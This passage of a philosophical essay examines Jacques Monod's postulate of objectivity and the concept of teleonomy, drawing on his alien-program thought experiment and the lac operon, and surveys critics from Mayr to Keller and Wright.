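# Monod's postulate of objectivity: science without final causes

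## Monod's rule against final causes, and whether it can be justified

Jacques Monod (1910–1976) was a French molecular biologist who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discoveries about how cells control protein production. In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), he argued that all of science rests on one rule, that explaining phenomena by final causes never yields true knowledge of nature. He called this rule the postulate of objectivity.

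A final cause is the purpose for which something exists or happens, offered as an explanation of it. An efficient cause is whatever brings the thing about. When an umbrella opens, the efficient cause is a hand pushing the slider up the shaft so that the ribs spread, and the final cause is keeping the owner dry. Both are good answers to the question of why it opened, but staying dry lies in the future and may never happen, since the wind can turn the umbrella inside out. This is not puzzling, because the owner's wish to stay dry comes before the opening and can cause the hand to move. But if someone claims that rain falls so that crops will grow, then either somebody wished for the crops beforehand or the explanation depends on an event that has not happened yet.

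The word "teleology" has two meanings that are easily confused. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, distinguish teleology as a form of explanation, in which something exists because of what it brings about, from teleology as a phenomenon that needs explaining, usually goal-directed behaviour. Swallows leaving each autumn are an example of the phenomenon. Saying that they leave because the south will be warm is a teleological explanation, and a person can accept the observation but reject the explanation. Much of the dispute over Monod depends on this distinction.

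### The text of the postulate

Monod calls the postulate the cornerstone of the scientific method. In the English edition, excerpted in the reading notes *Chance and Necessity by Jacques Monod*, he defines it as "the systematic denial" that anyone can reach true knowledge by "interpreting phenomena in terms of final causes". The theologian John Miles, an early critic of the book, summarized this as the claim that nature is objective and not projective, where "projective" means carrying out a plan.

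Monod thinks the rule can be dated exactly, to when Galileo and Descartes formulated the principle of inertia. In Aristotle's physics, a stone falls in order to reach its natural place. Under the principle of inertia, a moving body has no such goal and keeps its speed and direction until a force changes them. Monod says earlier thinkers had logic and experience, and even the idea of checking one against the other, but lacked the discipline of refusing to explain nature by purposes. He grants that the rule is a pure postulate that can never be demonstrated, since no one can imagine an experiment that would prove the absence of a purpose anywhere in nature. In his view, a scientist who sets the rule aside, even provisionally or in one limited field, has left science.

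Monod then finds that living things seem to break this rule. He describes a simple experiment in which a single cell of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* is put into a millilitre of water with a few milligrams of glucose and some mineral salts. Thirty-six hours later, the water holds several billion cells. They have turned about 40 per cent of the sugar into new cells and burned the rest to carbon dioxide and water. A calorimeter shows that the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of the cells and water together has risen by slightly more than the minimum that thermodynamics requires. All of this is consistent with physics. Yet the chemistry is all directed towards making more cells, and Monod thinks an observer cannot help seeing in it a "project", his word for the purpose that an object's structure embodies and its performance carries out.

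Monod argues that objectivity itself obliges the biologist to report that living things are goal-directed, because this is an observed fact. He calls this property teleonomy, to avoid treating the goal as a cause. The biologist therefore has to reject purposes as explanations while still acknowledging that organisms are goal-directed. Monod calls this "a profound epistemological contradiction", adds that it may only be apparent, and makes it the central problem of biology.

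In December 1971, a reviewer for The New York Review of Books thought the apparent contradiction was only an ambiguity in Monod's use of *projet* and *téléonomie*. The biologist Ernst Mayr had already cleared up the confusion for most of his colleagues by distinguishing teleonomy from teleology. This seems logically right, since a biologist can report that bacteria behave as if bent on multiplying without using that goal to explain anything. But biologists still have to explain the behaviour without appealing to its goal, which is a real problem even if "contradiction" is too strong a word for it. Monod's solution is natural selection, which lets him treat purposefulness as a product of copying and chance.

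### Vitalists and animists

Monod thought that everyone who had tried a different solution had given up the rule somewhere. He sorts them by where they think purpose operates. Vitalists hold that a purposive principle works only in living matter, so that life differs in kind from everything else. Animists hold that it works throughout the universe and has been driving cosmic history towards life and then humanity.

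The charge of breaking the postulate does not fit the vitalists well. In *Creative Evolution*, the philosopher Henri Bergson pictured life as a current forcing its way through matter. Monod concedes that this current has no goal, since evolution in Bergson's scheme has neither final nor efficient causes. Dresow and Love instead read Bergson as combining vitalism with a belief that evolution has goals. If Monod's reading is right, it is hard to see how Bergson breaks the postulate as Monod words it. The physicist Walter Elsasser, whom Monod groups with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, accepted that organisms violate no physical law but proposed additional "biotonic" laws that act only in living matter. Proposing such laws does not by itself attribute a purpose to nature. Monod answers Elsasser and Polanyi that biologists now understand genetic copying but not yet how an embryo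 takes shape, and that the vitalists' case rests on that gap in knowledge. He does not really use the postulate against them.

Monod calls the habit of reading human purposes into the rest of nature "animist projection". He starts with early humans, who could see that animals hunt, flee and guard their young in order to stay alive, and who then supposed that rivers, mountains and storms must have projects too, only better hidden. He finds the same habit in modern writers who believed they were following science. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, saw a single ascent from particles to humankind. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher, made progress a law of the whole cosmos. Friedrich Engels extended the Marxist dialectic from history to nature. His case best explains Monod's alarm, because Engels knew the science of his day well and still rejected both natural selection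 and the second law of thermodynamics in the name of the dialectic.

Loison (2015), in *Why did Jacques Monod make the choice of mechanistic determinism?*, recounts how Monod attacked the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko in the newspaper *Combat* in September 1948. Monod argued that Lysenko had won control of Soviet biology because his doctrine suited Marxist ideology, not because it was better science.

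### One name for three claims

Up to this point the postulate is a rule about how to do science, but Monod also uses the name for a claim about the world. In a *New York Times* interview of March 1971, quoted in Today in Science History's *Jacques Monod Quotes*, he glossed the postulate as the claim that "there is no plan, that there is no intention in the universe". That claim could be false even if every scientist followed the rule. In the last chapter of the book, he also describes accepting the postulate as an ethical choice, the founding act of what he calls the ethic of knowledge. He moves between the rule, the claim about the universe and the ethical choice as if support for one supported all three.

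Monod defends his rule against final causes mostly on historical grounds, arguing that modern science began when people adopted it and has grown by keeping to it. But Dresow and Love call it a myth that the Scientific Revolution drove teleological reasoning out of the natural sciences. They describe Robert Boyle as a mechanical philosopher who wanted to destroy Aristotelianism in all its guises, yet he also wrote a *Disquisition About the Final Causes of Natural Things*. In it he said that God framed the world as a mechanism and gave it laws of motion suited to the ends God had in mind. William Harvey also went on using Aristotle's kind of teleology in anatomy.

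Monod could fairly reply that Boyle's God sets up the machinery, but inside it one piece of matter pushes another, so a chemist in Boyle's laboratory could have worked all day without mentioning a purpose. Monod also says that the choice of scientific practice was unconscious at first, which is consistent with the people who made it describing it differently. But Boyle also wrote that some natural things are so exquisitely fitted to their uses that it would be close to blindness not to conclude that someone designed them for those uses, and this applies final causes to particular objects. And if Harvey could reason from purposes and still do lasting anatomy, then a scientist can set the rule aside in one field for a time without leaving science, which Monod had said was impossible. Monod can still defend the weaker and more plausible thesis that sciences have done better as they learned to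 leave final causes out of their finished explanations.

The rule is also less clear than Monod supposed. He describes the source of true knowledge as the systematic confrontation of logic with experience, and wonders why so simple an idea took a hundred thousand years to arrive. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books replied that each of those words names an old philosophical problem. It is unclear, for example, what counts as experience, or how anyone confronts logic with a fact. A working biochemist can ignore these problems, since laboratories run well enough without a theory of experience, but ignoring them is harder to excuse in someone who wants to use the same words to settle humanity's place in the universe.

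### From the rule to an indifferent universe

In his closing pages, Monod writes that man at last knows he is "alone in the unfeeling immensity of the universe", a gypsy on the edge of a world deaf to his music. The postulate cannot justify this claim to knowledge. If scientists agree in advance to accept no explanation by purposes, their explanations will contain no purposes, whether or not the universe has a plan. Similarly, someone who photographs a garden in black and white cannot learn from the prints whether the roses were red. Monod himself had said that no experiment could prove a purpose absent.

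Miles (1974), in *Jacques Monod and the Cure of Souls*, an essay in the journal *Zygon*, argued that the postulate is a working hypothesis within biology but becomes a philosophical principle when Monod applies it to everything. Its usefulness to biologists does not prove that principle. Roberts, in *The Anthropomorphic Illusion*, a Christian review from 1972, accepted the biochemistry with qualifications but denied that any of it showed that life has no purpose or meaning.

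The best reply on Monod's behalf appeals to evidence instead of the postulate. Biologists have found that mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, and they might have found otherwise. Even the reviewer for The New York Review of Books, who called the book a debacle, thought this argument very powerful against anyone who believes that evolution steers itself. The reviewer added that the argument depends entirely on mutation being causally independent of selection, and not on Monod's talk of "chance". Monod therefore has good evidence against a plan like Teilhard's, where the steering should show up somewhere in the biology, but none against a plan like Boyle's, where the ends lie behind the laws of motion and leave nothing to measure.

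Ilya Prigogine, who won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers attacked the picture of solitude from another side in *La nouvelle alliance* (1979). The title refers to Monod's sentence about the broken "old alliance" between man and nature. In *The Challenge to Science* (1984), their introduction to the English version, they argue that this loneliness came from classical physics, which took the basic laws to be deterministic and indifferent to the direction of time. Nature then looked like an automaton, and a living creature looked like a stranger in it. But most real processes are irreversible, and irreversible processes can produce order. One example in *The Evolution of Physical Laws and the Entropic Measure of Time* is Bénard cells, the regular pattern of circulation that appears in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. If matter organises itself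 like this, life is less separate from the rest of nature than classical physics made it seem.

None of this undermines the rule of method. The pattern in the heated liquid has efficient causes throughout, and nobody explains it by a purpose it serves. Stengers and Prigogine even describe science as guessing at "a reality unrelated to our beliefs, our ambitions, or our hopes", a phrase Monod could have written. Monod's hostility to purpose in biology did not depend on the old determinism either. Loison quotes a text from 1948 or 1949, during the Lysenko affair, in which Monod held that almost all scientific laws express probabilities, not certainties. He adopted a strictly mechanical view of molecules only in the 1950s.

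Prigogine and Stengers do question how unlikely life was. According to *Towards an evolutionary theory of the origin of life*, Monod explained life's beginning by a single, hugely improbable event and concluded that life had to be an exception in the universe. In one passage of his book he is more careful, writing that there are as yet "no legitimate grounds" for asserting or denying that life on Earth started only once and that the odds beforehand were next to nil. The question was still open in 2015, when *Emergence of life* described life as nearly inevitable on a planet with the Earth's chemistry. A commentator objected that life can obey every physical law and still have an origin close to a miracle. If life is common, Monod's word "alone" would be wrong in the sense that humans would have company. But he also meant that nobody intended us, and how common life is gives no evidence about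 that.

### The ethic of knowledge

Monod bases his ethics on an argument about the postulate's status. True knowledge, he says, contains no value judgements except the judgement that knowledge itself has value. Because the postulate defines what counts as true knowledge, nobody could have known it to be correct before accepting it. Accepting it was therefore a choice, and anyone who makes that choice values objective knowledge. This value judgement is the first proposition of an ethics that people impose on themselves instead of receiving from God or nature. Monod then asks for "authentic" speech and action, which always keep facts and values visibly apart, and he ends by offering the ethic as the only foundation for a real socialism.

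Monod's argument starts well, since a standard of knowledge cannot certify itself, as he admits. But he does not justify calling the choice of the postulate "ethical". People often adopt conventions and working assumptions without any moral commitment, as a chemist does when assuming for an afternoon that a sample is pure. Monod needs to show that choosing the postulate is different, but he shows only that the choice is not a piece of knowledge. Moving from valuing knowledge to making it the measure of every other value is an even larger step. A judge who insists on accurate testimony does not thereby learn what sentence would be just. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books found only "rhetorical phrases" at this point in the book, and asked why values should form a single system when a Darwinian might expect a population of values that change piecemeal.

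Miles objected that Monod says nobody can derive a way of living from how the world is made, and then tells his readers to wake up to how the world is made and act accordingly. Miles calls this religion, with submission to a cosmic fact in place of a cosmic will. He adds that holding a statement true because it is morally right to do so is what people ordinarily mean by faith. Monod can answer the charge of faith when he is defending his rule, because a rule is neither true nor false, and a person who adopts one for ethical reasons has not believed anything without evidence. That answer does not cover the claim that the universe has no plan, which is true or false whatever anyone chooses.

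Monod mentions a plainer defence of the rule in passing when he writes that the idea of objective knowledge has won recognition "solely because of its prodigious powers of performance". This defence is not circular, because people can see that a vaccine protects them without first accepting Monod's standard of knowledge. But he could not rely on it fully, because scientists who keep a rule because it works should relax it wherever it stops working, and he had told them never to do so. If the rule fails anywhere, it should be in biology, where the appearance of purpose is strongest. Whether it does fail there depends on how well biologists can explain what organisms do without appealing to the ends they seem to pursue.

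## A program that must tell made objects from natural ones: what teleonomy means

Before biologists can explain purposeful behaviour, they need a way to identify it. Monod looks for one at the start of *Chance and Necessity*. People call a knife artificial because they know someone made it for cutting, and a boulder natural because they know, or think they know, that nobody made it for anything. Both judgements draw on the human experience of making things. To find out whether objective criteria could replace that experience, Monod asks whether a programmer could write them into a computer program.

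Monod first imagines the computer on a spacecraft bound for Venus or Mars, where it would search for the products of intelligent beings. The program must rely on shape alone to identify them, because nobody knows what purposes such beings might have. He then reverses the situation so that his readers can check the results. Alien engineers send the machine to Earth, and it lands in the forest of Fontainebleau, near the village of Barbizon.

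### Shape and performance

The program applies two criteria, regularity and repetition. Physical forces seldom produce flat surfaces, right angles or exact symmetries, but made objects usually have them, at least roughly. Makers also tend to want the same thing more than once, so they produce many near-copies. Monod thinks repetition is the more decisive criterion. He limits the program to objects measured in centimetres, because molecules have simple, repeated shapes for purely chemical reasons.

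The machine compares the houses of Barbizon with the rocks of nearby Apremont and sorts them correctly. It then examines pebbles and the quartz crystals lying beside them, and classes the crystals as manufactured. A crystal's outward shape directly reflects the packing of its atoms, so the molecular geometry Monod had tried to exclude reappears at the larger scale. The engineers could easily correct this error, since crystallographers know all the possible crystal structures.

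A wild bees' honeycomb causes more trouble. Its cells are regular and repeated, so the machine puts it in the same class as the houses. That seems fair because bees made it, though there are good reasons to think that they build automatically, with no conscious plan. Everyone counts the bees themselves as natural, but the machine classes them as made objects too, because a bee's left side mirrors its right, and the hairs on its abdomen and the veins in its wings recur from one bee to the next with extraordinary fidelity. By the program's criteria, bees are the products of an industry far more advanced than the aliens' own.

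Amitabha Mukerjee, in reading notes on the book, doubts that repetition is a good criterion, because similarity depends on how closely one looks. Lentils are as uniform as charcoal briquettes, and red-vented bulbuls, a kind of songbird, look alike to people but not to each other. The lentils only repeat Monod's point about the bees, but the bulbuls raise a separate problem. The engineers must decide how much difference to ignore before the machine can count anything as a copy.

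Perhaps the program fails because it considers only shape, whereas people define an artefact mainly by its function. Monod therefore lets the machine also study what objects do. It compares horses running in a field with cars on a road and finds that both have structures suited to moving fast, though over different surfaces. It compares a vertebrate's eye with a camera and finds a lens, diaphragm, shutter and light-sensitive pigments in both. Information about function was supposed to separate artefacts from organisms, but it makes them harder to tell apart.

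Monod accepts this result. He thinks it would be arbitrary to say that a camera carries out the project of capturing images but an eye does not. He writes that the project that "explains" the camera is ultimately the same one to which the eye owes its structure. This is true of what the two objects do, but their origins differ, because only the camera was made by someone who already wanted what it would do. Monod's quotation marks around "explains" suggest that he saw the difficulty.

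Monod concludes that all living things are "objects endowed with a purpose or project", in the English wording given in *Chance and Necessity by Jacques Monod*. He calls this property teleonomy. It cannot define life by itself, because a camera would also qualify. Monod accepts that the camera's project belongs to the people who made it, but asks how a computer could discover this by examining the camera. The camera's finished structure and performance show that there is a project, but not whose it is.

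### How the object was built

The engineers therefore have to let the machine study an object's history, beginning with its construction. A honeycomb, a beaver dam, a Palaeolithic hand axe and a spacecraft all got their shapes from forces outside the material. The bonds within a piece of flint make it hard but don't give the axe its shape. An organism, however, owes its shape, down to the smallest detail, almost entirely to interactions inside itself. Monod calls this formation of shape from within "autonomous morphogenesis". He says outside conditions can disturb the process but cannot direct it. That is slightly too strong, since nest temperature determines the sex of many turtles, although the embryo's internal interactions still form its body.

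This test separates the bee from the honeycomb and the eye from the camera. But it also groups boulders with artefacts, since wind and water shape a boulder from outside, and crystals with organisms. Monod thinks the second grouping should make even a programmer who knows no biology wonder whether similar forces shape both, and much of the rest of his book argues that they do.

Monod distinguishes crystals from organisms by how much information they pass on. A structure as complex as a bee takes a great deal of information to specify, and the machine finds that this information always comes from another object of the same kind. Monod calls the capacity to pass it on unchanged reproductive invariance. Crystals have this capacity too. Some solutions will not crystallise until someone adds a seed crystal, and if a substance can form two kinds of crystal, the seed determines which kind grows.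 But a crystal passes on several orders of magnitude less information than the simplest known organism.

Organisms therefore differ from crystals in degree, as Monod says. He sets no threshold between them, and known objects do not require one because the gap is so wide. However, the machine could not classify an object that fell midway between the two.

The engineers set out to find the products of conscious planning, but they ended up with a good test for organisms. By combining the tests of performance and construction, they can also pick out useful objects shaped by something outside them. This class includes the honeycomb as well as the camera, because none of the tests detects a conscious plan.

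### Measuring a project by information

The thought experiment yields three properties: teleonomy, autonomous morphogenesis and reproductive invariance. Monod regards autonomous morphogenesis as more of a mechanism, which organisms use both to copy their information and to build their bodies. He distinguishes teleonomy from invariance even though every organism has both. A crystal can reproduce its structure without having any parts that serve a purpose. And in living cells, nucleic acids such as DNA carry the invariant information, while proteins do nearly all the purposeful work.

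Monod quantifies invariance by a species' "invariance content", the amount of information that must pass from one generation to the next to preserve the structure typical of the species. Teleonomy is harder to quantify because, as he admits, the idea of a project is subjective. He treats all particular projects, such as capturing images with eyes or moving the body with legs, as parts of a single one, the preservation and multiplication of the species. More exactly, he defines this essential project as "the transmission from generation to generation of the invariance content" of the species. Anything that contributes to it, even indirectly, is teleonomic. Play among young mammals counts, for example, because it helps them develop and holds the group together.

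Monod says he chooses this essential project arbitrarily, and he seems to underestimate how much he is conceding. He holds that the goal-directedness of organisms is an observed fact, but he has stipulated what the goal is. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. The sting would be a failure if the goal were the bee's own survival, but under Monod's definition it succeeds if it protects the colony. There are good biological reasons for his choice, but the alien machine could not have found them by watching one bee. The definition also makes teleonomy depend on invariance, because nobody can say whether a structure is teleonomic without knowing what the species has to transmit.

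Monod then defines the "teleonomic level" of a species as the average amount of information each individual must transfer to pass the invariance content to the next generation. His example is a poet who is too shy to tell a woman he loves her and can express his desire only in the poems he dedicates to her. The poems win her over, and she sleeps with him. They have contributed to the essential project, so the information in them counts toward the total.

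Monod notes that a mouse and a human have about the same invariance content, meaning that the two species transmit similar amounts of genetic information. But humans do far more elaborate things in order to transmit it. Monod uses this comparison to show that invariance content and teleonomic information are separate quantities. Dresow and Love lose this distinction when they gloss "invariance content" as "teleonomic information".

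He admits that nobody can measure the teleonomic level in practice, and claims only that it lets biologists rank species roughly. But the definition is unclear. It refers to information that individuals *must* transfer, and the woman might have accepted a plain invitation to dinner. Counting only the indispensable minimum would exclude the poems, while counting everything that helped would make the total depend on how finely a biologist describes each gesture and line of verse. Monod gives no rule for choosing between these readings, so the ranking rests on an impression of how elaborate each species' behaviour is.

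### Other meanings of the word

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy" in 1958, in a chapter on adaptation. According to Dresow and Love, he thought the study of adaptation had suffered from its association with Aristotle, whom he took to believe that purposes directly produce their effects. On that view, fish have swim bladders because they need to control their buoyancy. Pittendrigh wanted a word that would let biologists describe a system as directed towards an end without implying that the end had caused anything. Dresow and Love object that he misread Aristotle, who carefully separated final from efficient causes. But they think he found a real gap in Aristotle's biology, because Aristotle took the fish's need for granted and did not ask how fish came to have it.

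Ernst Mayr tied teleonomy to the idea of a program. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Unlike the screech owl nesting beside it, the warbler has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. The days had grown short enough to make it ready to leave. Finally, a mass of cold air arrived that day.

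Mayr thought the warbler acts purposefully because it follows a genetic program that natural selection has favoured. Such programs can leave much to experience. A newly hatched goose will follow the first moving thing it meets, whereas a young cowbird raised by birds of another species seeks out other cowbirds although it has never seen one. Mayr applied the same idea to machines. In a passage that *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993) reproduces from the essay, he wrote that an animal's programmed action is "no more nor less purposive than the actions of a computer". Evolution has no program, so Mayr would not call it purposeful.

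The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams gave "teleonomy" another meaning in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). According to Dresow and Love, he used it for the branch of research that studies the functions of traits.

| | What "teleonomy" names | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pittendrigh, 1958 | The end-directed organisation of living things | Evolution, because populations lack this organisation |
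| Mayr, 1961 and 1974 | Processes and behaviour that follow a program | Evolution, and body parts considered simply as structures |
| Williams, 1966 | The study of what traits are for | The goal-directedness of organisms, which is its subject matter |
| Monod, 1970 | Everything that helps a species transmit its invariance content | Whatever does not help |

Some cases fit one of these definitions but not the other. An eye is teleonomic for Monod but not for Mayr, who reserved the word for processes and behaviour. If a moth circles a lamp until it dies, Mayr can call its flight teleonomic because the moth is following its program, but Monod can't because the flight does nothing for the species.

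### Whether biologists need the word

In *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (1974), Mayr criticised Monod's use of "teleonomy". According to Dresow and Love, he complained that Monod had made it indistinguishable from adaptation. They find this "curious", since the same is true of Pittendrigh's original definition, but that does not answer the complaint. Mayr was largely right if "adaptation" means any feature that serves an organism's ends. If it means a trait that natural selection favoured for its effects, Monod's teleonomy is wider, because it includes the poet's verses, which no process of selection produced. Either way, Monod's term covers so much that a biologist can learn little from it about how a particular structure or activity arose.

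Dresow and Love think that biologists can now do without the word "teleonomy". It appealed to people who wanted to distance themselves from vitalism, and that need faded along with vitalism. From the 1970s, philosophers also argued that one kind of teleological explanation is legitimate. A trait can exist because of what it does, if that means what earlier copies of the trait did for the organism's ancestors. If so, biologists have no reason to avoid teleological explanation altogether. Dresow and Love add that nobody has settled which systems or activities count as teleonomic, and that biologists don't agree on what "goal-directed" means either. They conclude that "teleonomy" is a synonym for goal-directedness and is just as vague.

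The charge of vagueness is fair, as the eye and the moth show. But the word can still mark behaviour that needs explaining without endorsing any explanation of it. Mayr illustrated the value of this by comparing two sentences about a wood thrush. In one, the bird migrates in the fall "in order to escape" the cold and the shortage of food. In the other, it migrates "and thereby escapes" them. The second sounds more scientific, but it omits the fact that the migration is goal-directed, and would be just as true if the bird had reached the warmth by accident. A biologist can use a word like "teleonomic" to keep that fact without suggesting that the coming winter causes the migration before it arrives.

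Dresow and Love reply to this defence that context usually makes clear whether someone is describing behaviour or explaining it. They are right, and a careful writer can say "goal-directed" instead. But the distinction between description and explanation is still necessary. The machine can correctly describe both the eye and the camera as devices for capturing images, although somebody's intention is part of the explanation only for the camera. Biologists need the distinction even when they use the respectable kind of teleological explanation, because they have to describe what a structure does before they can find out whether its past effects explain why it exists.

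## A bacterium that meets lactose: can mechanism and selection replace purpose?

Monod spent most of his career studying a behaviour that biologists can now explain. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but it needs certain proteins to do so, and it makes them in quantity only when lactose or a similar sugar is present. Making them at other times would waste material and energy, so the cell behaves as if it knew what it needed.

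In his Nobel lecture, *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions*, Monod (1965) recalled coming across the problem by accident in 1940, when he was measuring how fast bacteria grew on pairs of sugars. On some pairs they grew steadily, but on others they grew, stopped completely and then grew again. With glucose and lactose, for example, the cells use up the glucose and then pause while they make the proteins they need to use lactose. Monod showed his result to André Lwoff at the Pasteur Institute, who thought it might have to do with "enzyme adaptation", which Monod had never heard of. This was the name for the way cells produce an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, when they meet the substance it acts on.

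### How the switch works

The cell makes three proteins together. A permease brings lactose into the cell, and the enzyme β-galactosidase splits it into two simpler sugars. Nobody in 1965 knew what the third protein, a transacetylase, did for the cell.

The cell constantly makes another protein, the repressor, from a separate regulator gene. The repressor binds to a short stretch of DNA called the operator, next to the genes for the three proteins. While the repressor is bound there, the cell cannot copy those genes into messenger RNA, which it uses to build proteins. But certain sugars, which biologists call inducers, can bind to the repressor and change its shape, so that it detaches from the operator. The cell then copies the genes and builds the proteins. When the inducer runs out, the repressor binds to the operator again and the cell stops making the three proteins.

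In *Chance and Necessity*, Monod says that cells without an inducer make these proteins at a rate of about one molecule every five generations. About two minutes after someone adds an inducer, the rate rises roughly a thousandfold.

Until 1957 Monod tried to save the idea that an inducer must be structurally related to the enzyme whose production it starts. An experiment he did with Arthur Pardee and François Jacob suggested a different mechanism. They used bacterial mating to inject working copies of the regulator gene and the β-galactosidase gene into cells that had only defective ones. The cells immediately made the enzyme at full speed without an inducer, and only slowly came to need one. Evidently the new regulator gene was producing something that built up in the cell and blocked the enzyme's production. The inducer therefore works by "inhibiting an inhibitor", an idea that Monod and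 his colleague Melvin Cohn had earlier debated half in jest as the "theory of double bluff".

In 1965 the repressor was still an inference. Monod compared himself to a police inspector who finds a corpse with a dagger in its back and concludes that there is a murderer. But the inference led to a prediction. If the repressor has to bind both the operator and the inducer, some mutation should destroy only its ability to bind the inducer, leaving the cell unable to use lactose even though its genes for the three proteins are intact. Monod and his colleagues found two such mutants, and other researchers isolated a repressor the year after the Nobel Prize, according to BBVA OpenMind. *Enzymatic cybernetics* (Gayon, 2015) describes an unpublished manuscript from the summer of 1959 in which Monod left the molecular mechanisms to essays he hoped to write ten to fifteen years later. Progress was faster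 than he had expected, and biologists solved most of the puzzle within two years.

### Inducers that do the cell no good

Monod, Cohn and Germaine Cohen-Bazire compared many galactosides, compounds containing the sugar galactose, to find out whether the enzyme could split each compound and whether the compound made cells produce the enzyme. Monod gave five examples in his lecture.

| Compound | Does the enzyme split it? | Does it start production? |
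|---|---|---|
| Lactose | Yes | No |
| Methyl-galactoside | Yes, but it binds weakly | Yes |
| Methyl-thiogalactoside | No | Yes, strongly |
| Phenyl-galactoside | Yes, very well | No |
| Phenyl-thiogalactoside | No | No, and it counteracts inducers |

The result for lactose looks absurd, since cells do start making the enzyme when fed lactose. Biochemists later found that the few enzyme molecules already in the cell turn some of the lactose into a close relative, allolactose, which binds to the repressor.

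Methyl-thiogalactoside is more informative about purpose, because the cell makes the proteins even though it gets no food from the compound. Monod called such compounds gratuitous inducers, borrowing the word "gratuitous" from the novelist André Gide, according to the geneticist Antoine Danchin in *Order and necessity* (1987). Monod, Jacob and David Perrin also found that induction worked perfectly in mutants whose altered enzyme could not bind galactosides.

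Monod and Jacob discussed these mutants in their 1961 paper *Teleonomic mechanisms in cellular metabolism, growth, and differentiation*. In a passage that Danchin quotes, they took the mutants as proof that an inducer does not mould the enzyme, because its effect does not depend on the shape of the site where the enzyme binds its sugar. They noted a similar change in ideas about antibodies. Biologists were giving up the theory that a foreign molecule shapes the antibody that will bind it, in favour of theories that the molecule selects an antibody the body can already make.

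Normally a sugar that acts as a signal and a sugar that feeds the cell arrive together, so nobody could tell which of them the cell was responding to. Methyl-thiogalactoside acts as a signal but does not feed the cell, and the cell still responds. This rules out the idea that the benefit brings about the response. It does not show that the circuit has no purpose, since someone who puts up an umbrella after seeing drops on the window has a purpose even if the drops come from a neighbour's hose.

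Monod generalised the finding and called it gratuity, meaning that no chemical necessity links a signal to the reaction it controls. An enzyme has to fit the molecule it works on, but in a protein like the repressor, the signal binds at one place and changes what the protein does at another, so the connection depends only on how the protein is built. Monod called such proteins allosteric. He argued that cells could never have evolved their networks of control if signals could control only the reactions they were chemically suited to. With allosteric proteins, almost any signal can come to control almost any reaction, and selection can keep the combinations that help.

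Monod saw a danger in this freedom. A biologist can explain any physiological puzzle on paper by inventing a few allosteric proteins, and Monod's friend Boris Magasanik called allostery the most decadent theory in biology. An explanation that would fit anything is little better than saying that the cell does what it needs. This criticism does not apply to the lactose circuit, because Monod predicted particular mutants and could have failed to find them.

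### Why the circuit exists

The mechanism explains how a cell responds to lactose but not why cells have such a mechanism. According to Gayon, Monod was already arguing in 1959 that all biological explanation has both a functional and an evolutionary side. Monod's evolutionary explanation in *Chance and Necessity* depends on the claim that "invariance necessarily precedes teleonomy," meaning that living things had to copy their structure before they could acquire purposeful features.

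A simplified history of the lactose circuit shows why the order matters. Suppose some ancestral cells made the digestive proteins all the time. In one of them, a copying error altered another protein so that it happened to block the genes for the digestive proteins when no lactose was around. That cell wasted less and divided slightly faster. Its descendants inherited the error, because a cell copies an altered gene as faithfully as the original, and eventually they outnumbered the rest. Nobody watched this happen, and the real history was surely messier, but no step in this simplified version depends on lactose the cell has not yet met.

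Monod removes the apparent contradiction between objectivity and teleonomy by accepting that goal-directed behaviour is real and explaining it through copying, error and unequal multiplication. If purpose came first, it would have to guide the changes and would need an explanation of its own. Monod thought that vitalists and animists had made the mistake of putting purpose first, and that selection was the only theory so far proposed that was consistent with his postulate.

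Monod's argument requires the errors to occur by chance, and he distinguishes two meanings of the word. The outcome of roulette is uncertain only because nobody can control the ball precisely enough. In an "absolute coincidence", two independent chains of events meet. In his example, Dr Brown is hurrying to a patient when Jones, a carpenter mending a roof, drops his hammer and kills him. Physics determines the hammer's path, and the doctor has a good reason to be in the street, but the two chains of events are unrelated. In the same way, whatever alters a cell's DNA has nothing to do with how the altered protein will work. Monod adds that mutations are quantum events and therefore unpredictable in principle, but says that his argument does not depend on this.

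Monod then concedes too much when he allows that a completely deterministic world, where the hammer was always going to hit the doctor, would have no chance in it. Even in that world, the doctor's passing would not cause the hammer to fall. Biologists need only the corresponding claim that a mutation's usefulness does not cause it to happen.

Good evidence supports that claim. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed them to a virus. The number of resistant cells varied enormously between cultures, as expected if resistance arose at random times before the virus arrived. Monod thought he had never read a paper with more enthusiasm. With Alice Audureau he had studied a similar case, a strain that could not use lactose but occasionally produced mutants that could. Unlike their parents, the mutants could make the digestive proteins when lactose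 was present. "Adaptation" to lactose can therefore mean either a reversible response that the sugar triggers within minutes or a rare inherited change that the sugar favours only after it has happened. The difference mattered in France. Lamarck had thought that organisms could pass on what they acquired during life, and according to Loison, a tradition going back to him was still alive there in the 1950s.

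Keller (2015), in *Doing justice to allosteric regulation*, objects to Monod's starting point. DNA needs enzymes to copy it, and others to check the new strand and repair damage, or errors would soon destroy the information it carries. Faithful copying is therefore a product of long evolution. Keller concludes that some goal-directed regulation must have existed before natural selection, because the first dividing cells already needed working parts. She thinks those parts arose through a simpler kind of selection, in which whatever helped a system persist was more likely to remain.

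Monod could reply that selection can begin with crude copying and then improve it. But he cannot claim that the accurate copying in modern cells came before all purposeful organisation. Keller's objection weakens his account of the order of events more than it weakens his postulate, since nothing in her alternative happens for the sake of a future end.

### Whether selection is itself teleological

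The philosopher Larry Wright, in *Functions* (1973), challenged Monod's assumption that explaining a feature by selection means explaining it without a purpose. On Wright's analysis, a thing has the function of doing X if it is there because it does X, and it does X as a result of being there. The repressor is there because it keeps the genes switched off when there is no suitable sugar, and it keeps them off as a result of being there. If Wright's analysis is correct, explaining the repressor by selection means explaining it by what it is for.

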